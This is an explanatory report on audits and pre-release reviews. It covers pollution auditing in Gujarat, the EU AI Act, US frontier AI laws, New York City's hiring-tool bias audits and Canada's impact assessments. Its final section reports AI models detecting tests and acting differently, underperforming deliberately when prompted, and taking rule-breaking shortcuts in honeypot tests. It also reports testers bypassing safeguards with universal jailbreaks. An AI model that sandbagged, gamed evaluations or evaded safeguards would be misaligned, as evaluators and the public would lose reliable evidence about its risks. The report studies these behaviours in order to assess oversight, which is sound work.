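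The conflict of interest is easier to see in British building products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the official investigation into a 2017 London fire that killed 72 people, examined certificates that commercial bodies had issued for the tower's cladding panels and for an insulation product. By the time the tower was refurbished, such certificates had become a powerful marketing tool for manufacturers. Certifiers were therefore selling manufacturers a document whose value depended on it being favourable.

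### Would the Gujarat reform work elsewhere?

The Gujarat system relied on having plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 audit firms were active, more firms volunteered than the scheme could use, and separate engineering colleges could do the repeat checks. If only three firms understand a technology, choosing one at random changes little, because the client will probably meet all three again. The firm that repeats the work will also compete with the first, which gives it a reason to find fault or trade favours.

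Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in fields where expertise about one client is expensive to acquire, so that each has time to learn the client's business. They note that auditors in a small market have more valuable reputations to protect, which might keep them honest. But even in very concentrated markets in the United States, they point out, reporting has not stayed reliable without a regulator watching.

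Britain is trying to expand its capacity to test construction products. *Construction products reform*, by the law firm BCLP, describes a shortage of testing capacity and possible conflicts of interest among certifiers. Under the proposals in the housing ministry's (MHCLG) *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), a national regulator would license every certifier and the government would develop public testing, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime*. Public laboratories could do some of what the Gujarat colleges did by checking private testers' reports. At least at first, though, they would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

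The lack of an agreed measurement is probably the greater obstacle. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college used the same technology to measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. But two honest corruption reviewers can differ enormously over how many risks a draft law contains. The same is largely true of predictions about a wetland in twenty years and of many judgements about AI systems. In such cases, a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer would reward auditors for guessing the usual opinion, and an auditor who found something new would lose money.

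A regulator can still check whether the auditor visited the site, took the samples and kept the raw data, even if experts disagree about what the data mean. David Rahman describes another check in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite. The person paying for the review secretly changes something and sees whether the reviewer reports it. For example, they could send a certifier a sample with a known defect. Checking whether the certifier found it doesn't require agreement on how to measure the quality of the whole product. But this method only tests for defects that somebody has already thought of.

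Random assignment and central payment do not need an agreed measure, so a government could introduce them almost anywhere. Setting the fee would be harder. In Gujarat, the regulator's own sampling charges showed what a proper audit should cost. Where nobody has defined a proper audit, a careless auditor earns the same flat fee as a thorough one while spending less.

Accurate reports also need to have consequences for the polluter. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were the ones that faced those penalties. By the time a developer's environmental statement turns out to be wrong, the developer already has permission and has usually finished building, so a more honest consultant would help mainly if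 the authority read the statement sceptically before deciding.

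## Which reviews must AI developers now undergo?

As of December 2026, neither American nor EU law requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a powerful general-purpose AI model. Governments have imposed other duties around release, which public debate often lumps together as "audits" or "safety testing". A pre-release review must finish before a system reaches users. A periodic audit checks at regular intervals whether a company is following certain rules. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report information, whether or not anyone outside examines it. Some older rules are narrower, such as New York City's audits of hiring tools and Canada's assessments of automated decisions by federal departments.

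### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or recognising faces. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

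For nearly all the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies and enters it in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that outside assessors currently have a role only in the listed use of biometrics. The assessor is a notified body, the same kind of private certifier that PIP chose for its breast implants. Even a biometric provider may generally assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards organisations write to detail the Act's requirements.

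AI in a regulated product goes through the product's existing review procedure. If a medical device needs review by a notified body, that body will check the AI as well. Where product law lets manufacturers certify themselves if they follow standards, they may still do so, provided they have also followed standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, even though it serves a listed use. The provider must write down its reasons, register the system and give the reasons to any authority that asks. This is stricter than Slovakia's tick-box form, but no outsider has to read the reasons before the system goes on sale.

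None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union says it delayed the rules because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. A reviewer without an agreed standard does have little to check against, but the Commission proposed the delay in one of the omnibus packages that had no impact assessment.

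The new dates also leave a gap, because systems already on the market when the rules start need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without ever assessing it. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the provider has until August 2030 to comply. Developers update software often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption in time, but providers still have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

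One amendment partly addresses companies choosing their own reviewers. If a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the provider now applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and can be removed immediately for poor work. The provider still pays the body directly, and the Gujarat experiment does not show whether assignment alone would help. Few systems will take this route because it excludes AI in regulated products, leaving mainly biometric systems.

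Some organisations must also assess how high-risk systems will affect people's rights before using them. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must identify who could suffer harm and how, plan human oversight and notify the authority, but do not need its approval. The duty also starts in December 2027. Under the amendments, an organisation may refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the EU's AI Office will produce a questionnaire, which may be automated. That will save work, though a standard questionnaire is easier to fill in without thinking.

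The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, normally before release, and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators.

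This is the closest EU law comes to a pre-release review of a frontier model. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Union notes that the codes have limited legal effect, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

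### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

All three mainly address catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that rejects job applicants because of their race falls outside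 this definition, however many people it affects.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the deadline as "before, or concurrently with" release, so outsiders may first see the summary on the day the model comes out. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

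These disclosure rules also involve a review by the developer. The framework must cover how the developer weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine. The developer also chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. Because it can comply fully with lax thresholds but risks a fine if it fails to meet strict ones, it has a reason to promise less.

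California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so release would have depended on the assessment's findings. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, replaced that text with rules closer to California's. It also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

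Illinois, by contrast, will require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, describes the audit in detail. Law firms' summaries of the signed act match that version on the start date, the revenue threshold and the fines.

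Each year, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

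To limit conflicts of interest, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the bill does not stop it from hiring a different one the next year. Gujarat's old system had similar protections, yet its audits were unreliable. AI auditors may do better, but Illinois has no equivalent of the repeat checks that the Gujarat researchers used, so nothing in the bill would reveal unreliable audits.

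The audit covers compliance, and a developer can comply with a weak framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose model later proved dangerous. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, which is accurate if "verification" means checking compliance.

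A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the developer does not have to answer the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum for general-purpose models is at least 3%.

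### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado's 2024 AI law was closer to the EU's approach. It covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required organisations using them to assess the risk of discrimination. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to revise the law. This description does not include any changes legislators made in 2026.

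Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws, so far with limited success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both completed their AI laws after he signed it.

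The Illinois bill would also let developers comply by following federal rules that the state had designated as equivalent. Those rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so a weaker federal law would not be enough unless Congress overrode the state law. New York offers a similar option, but only for incident reports.

### Voluntary commitments

The federal government has so far preferred agreements with companies. The vice president praised this preference when the administration launched its accord on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'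 Safety Accord*).

The accord contained no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they have agreed what the auditors should check. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor can wait a few weeks for a standard, so this sequence may do little harm. Who writes the standards matters more, because companies that write their own will face much the same test as in Illinois, without the fines. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,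 Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is more explicit about testing models. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to the Dutch government's copy of the text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This should also be consistent with existing practices, so a developer that currently allows little outside testing could claim to be keeping its promise.

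Another passage commits the signatories, without that qualification, to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. But developers have nothing to comply with in a country that has not set a standard. The text has no deadlines or penalties, and the French group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on the Dutch government's list of signatories.

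### Which of these come before release?

| Instrument and start | Trigger | Reviewer and standard | Timing | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment, December 2027 | Sale of a system for most listed high-risk uses | Provider, against the AI Act | Before release | Database entry | Provider must fix it; authorities can act later |
| EU outside assessment, December 2027 (biometrics) or August 2028 (products) | Sale of some biometric systems and regulated products | Notified body, against the AI Act | Before release | Little of the assessment itself | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
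| EU rights assessment, December 2027 | First use by public bodies and some firms | The organisation using the system, against people's rights | Before use | Summary, mainly from public bodies | Nothing automatic |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk, August 2025 | Release of the model | Developer, with AI Office oversight | Before and after release | Summary of training data | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
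| California SB 53, January 2026 | Release of a frontier model | Developer, against its own framework | By release day | Framework and risk summary | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Release of a frontier model | Developer, against its own framework | By release day | Framework and risk summary | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 audit, January 2028 | Every year, for large developers | Hired auditor, against the law and the developer's framework | Any time in the year | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
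| White House accord, auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary signature | Internal team and hired auditor; standards due in January | Not tied to release | Not yet clear | No penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Where appropriate" | Independent evaluators, no common standard yet | Not fixed | Non-sensitive findings | No penalty |

The EU's outside assessment is the only requirement in the table that lets somebody other than the developer or user block a system in advance. It will mostly cover biometric systems and products such as medical devices, and it starts in December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's self-assessments and rights assessments also come before release or use, but the organisation that wants to release or use the system carries them out. The Illinois audit is independent, but auditors may examine a model's paperwork months after millions of people have started using the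 model.

A duty that comes after a model's release can still be useful. Developers keep changing their models, so a yearly audit may reveal that a company has stopped running tests it promised. A published risk summary also gives critics something to quote, as the Lithuanian agency's opinions did. But a politician who says the Illinois law requires developers to test models before release is overstating the protection it provides.

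Tying reviews to release also works poorly for models that companies use only internally. The New York and Illinois texts count a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so an in-house model never requires a public risk report. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and neither state has to approve them before the developer starts using the model.

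## What did the first mandatory AI assessments produce?

Most of the reviews that the newest AI laws require have not started, but three older, narrower rules have a record. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, Canada's federal government has required assessments of automated decisions since 2019, and European organisations have had to assess risky uses of personal data since 2018. New York's rule has had the closest scrutiny, from academic researchers and a state auditor.

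### How New York City measures bias

Local Law 144 covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that scores, ranks or filters people for jobs or promotions. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains how to calculate impact ratios. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection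 rate.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 men and 21 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.70. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool.

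The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. Suppose 60 of the men and 30 of the women could do the job well, and compare three hypothetical tools.

| Tool | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | Capable men selected (of 60) | Capable women selected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but harsher on women | 60 | 21 | 0.70 | 54 | 20 |
| Picks 30% of each group at random | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | about 18 | about 9 |
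| Accurate on men, random on women | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 54 | about 9 |

The tool that picks women at random has a perfect ratio, although it rejects about 21 of the 30 capable women and only 6 of the 60 capable men. An auditor following the city's method would fault only the harsher tool, which selects twice as many capable women. The method also leaves out age and disability.

Some audits could not have detected even the bias that the ratio measures. The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour nobody on average, so such an audit would probably give any tool a good ratio. Only 16% of the audit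 reports used test data, and not all of those used random scores.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came from a list that included some employers already known to have published audits, so the share among all New York employers was probably lower.

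The law makes it impossible to tell whether these figures reflect mass disobedience, as they seem to. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms can therefore buy the same software and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer judges whether its own use is covered, and nobody outside the company can formally challenge the answer.

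A missing report could therefore mean that the employer used no such tool, had decided its tool was out of scope, was still looking for an auditor, or had the audit done but kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that obey the law but not those that break it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

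Coverage was the first part of the review process to fail. Nobody knows how many hiring tools in New York need an audit, whereas Moldova's corruption reviewers knew how many government decisions had skipped their review. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not require an audit, so the gap does not measure evasion.

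The audits that employers published probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told another research team that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would break that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

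The penalties help explain why, since an employer with a biased tool may save money by breaking the law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks less favourable. In 53% of its audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

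Missing data could hide more ratios below 0.8. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left out some applicants because they had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, the women's rate would fall to 27 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like this one, and 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

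Many employers also seem to have stopped after one audit, although the law requires one every year that they use the tool. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. Those who knew how the city had written the rules said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool.

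Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor that built the software often holds the records, and the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data needed for the audit. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers were an obstacle.

The rules allowed so much freedom in choosing data that, as one auditor admitted, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave excellent results. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed half were women, because about half of Americans are.

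The people interviewed also disagreed about what an independent auditor was. Some auditors sold advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor who gave advice was no longer an auditor. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. The client usually chose and paid the auditor, as in Gujarat, but New York had nobody to repeat the auditor's measurements.

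Several auditors said the work had led clients to document their systems and discuss bias. One described clients who first insisted the data must be wrong, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. So some audits found problems, and some employers may have fixed them, but the law did not require employers to make fixes or record them.

### Checking the city's checks

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

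If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city had detected about 6% of them. If only half were real, it would still have missed about seven in eight. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the exercise could not catch a company that had published nothing, which may well be the more common violation.

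For everyone else, the city relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Better routing would help, but even a perfect hotline would probably receive few complaints, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

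The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified.

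The first half of this explanation is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and then loses most of them would have little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The point about resources is fairer, since the city has many thousands of employers. But the department had already found time to read the 32 companies' audits, and did so without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

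New York City has expanded its capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but it does not appear to have announced a penalty as of early December 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as quiet in August. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says the department enforcing the law has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert advises companies to list their hiring tools now, though law firms have an interest in warning clients about enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to use existing laws against harmful AI.

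Strict enforcement would fix coverage, but the law does not require an employer to act on a bad ratio, so there is no acceptance step for the city to enforce. Whether hiring has become fairer is also unknown. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which may provide the first official evidence.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rule does attach consequences to the result. Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. Before a system goes into use, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought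 after April 2020, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. An earlier version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce the risk. The answers about risk produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

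A system's level determines its safeguards. From Level II upwards, experts must review the system, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The Government of Canada specifies that only a new assessment can lower the level, so adopting these safeguards does not. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant change to a system requires a new assessment, but a security patch does not.

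A department can influence its own level, however. For most of the tool's history, a department that scored at least 80% on the mitigation questions could deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system for screening visa applications scores 55%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction is sensible if the department really has reduced the risk, but the department answers the questions about its own system and has an obvious reason to rate itself generously.

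Canada's questionnaire is still better designed than New York's audit in one respect, because a high score automatically creates duties. Coverage was again the weak step. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police among the bodies that had used the process. But by spring 2024, departments had published only about 20 assessments. Around the same time, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 federal uses of AI and automation.

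Dividing 20 by 300 would understate compliance, because many of the systems on the register were chatbots, research projects or tools older than the directive. There was no official count available of the systems that needed an assessment. Since late 2025 the government has published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, which makes it possible to check each entry against the published assessments.

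The government has reviewed the directive several times. GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper rather than an official position, listed problems with the directive's scope, its periodic reviews, the experts' reviews and the timing of publication. The government then changed the rules (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*), and a fourth review followed. A Government of Canada (2025) guide to the experts' reviews is meant to make them more consistent and robust, which suggests that they had been uneven. These reviews and changes seem to have concentrated on procedure. The published assessments cannot show whether people received fewer wrong decisions as a result, because departments complete them before the system is in use.

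### Data protection impact assessments

European law has required data protection impact assessments since May 2018. An organisation must carry one out before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, as many AI systems do. Organisations rarely have to publish these assessments, so their overall effect is hard to measure. In a few well-documented cases, the results varied widely.

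In 2018 the Dutch government commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 of its workstations. The assessors reported eight high risks, largely because the software sent Microsoft data about how individuals used it. Microsoft agreed to changes, and in July 2019 a second assessment concluded that the eight risks no longer applied to the new desktop version. The assessors worked for the government rather than Microsoft, and the government was a large enough customer that Microsoft wanted to keep it.

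Mandatory assessments were not always completed before a programme began. The government launched England's Test and Trace programme, which collected the contacts of people with Covid-19, in May 2020 without completing one, and admitted this in July after privacy campaigners threatened to go to court. The pandemic made the launch urgent, but the programme handled health data about a large part of the population.

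South Wales Police did carry out an assessment before scanning crowds with facial recognition software, but the assessment failed to detect problems. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. The court also found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Nobody established this until a resident sued. These cases became known through published reports or lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to ordinary assessments that are not made public.

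### Should early rules count as pilots?

One auditor compared Local Law 144 to a first pancake, which always comes out badly, and told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." The argument has some merit. In 2023 there were no agreed standards for auditing hiring software and hardly any auditors, but by late 2024 at least 11 organisations had produced published audits.

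The law also changed some behaviour without any enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may have spared some applicants a biased tool or returned them to biased human recruiters, whom nobody audits.

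A pilot should also produce information that others can use, and New York's did this badly. The city did not collect the audits in one place, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Canada did better by publishing its assessments on a public website, and the government has revised the questionnaire and the directive after reviewing them.

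Later American laws have not kept New York's audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, based partly on New York's, that takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to give notices instead of commissioning bias audits. An Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, a consequence that New York's law did not include.

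Connecticut's lawmakers may have concluded that the audits achieved little, or they may have heard the same complaints from employers as New York's lawmakers did. Their law does give employers a reason to test their tools, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. In New York, a published test could mainly help the people suing the employer.

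## Can testing before release find what is dangerous about an AI model?

New York's bias auditors work from records of what a hiring tool has already done to real applicants. Nobody has such records for an AI model before its release, so testers have to predict both what it could do and what it would do once many people are using it. The consultants who write environmental statements also struggle with prediction, but AI testers have the added problem that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

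### How testers examine a model

Some tests look for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tested more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its cybersecurity tests, the model has to hack through a simulated network to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. A model that finds the flag within the rules has shown that it can break into that kind of network.

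A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, while later users can keep trying for months. A model can also underperform deliberately. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that some models could do this when testers prompted them to. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting such underperformance.

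Temptation tests, often called honeypots, examine behaviour instead of ability. Testers stage a situation in which the model could get ahead by breaking a rule, such as using somebody else's password to finish a difficult task, and watch what it does. A model that uses the password will break the rule in at least some conditions, but one that leaves it alone may be trustworthy or may have realised that the situation was staged. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for its May 2026 publication *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots means much.

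In expert probing, specialists work with the model on problems from their own field, and other experts judge the results. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's findings. Thirteen of the 16 people who worked on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without a model, and that the work done with an earlier model would have taken 8.4. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

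Expert probing shows how much a model helps the participants in the time they have. It is weaker evidence of how much the model would help a patient amateur or a well-funded laboratory. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, agreed but complained that the company had not explained what higher number would have reached it.

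Testers also try to bypass a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests, and record how long this takes. According to the UK government, AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time it needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A failed attempt would not prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, because attackers can spend longer on it than the testers did.

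### What a clean result is worth

Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 new models are dangerous. A test catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test then passes 50 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test. If the test catches only a fifth of the dangerous models, the chance after a pass is about 9%.

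| | Test catches half | Test catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 50 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 36% | 18% |

A flag is much more informative than a pass in both cases, although most flagged models are safe. A pass would be strongly reassuring only if the test missed very few dangerous models. If it caught 90% of them, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing would fall to about 1%.

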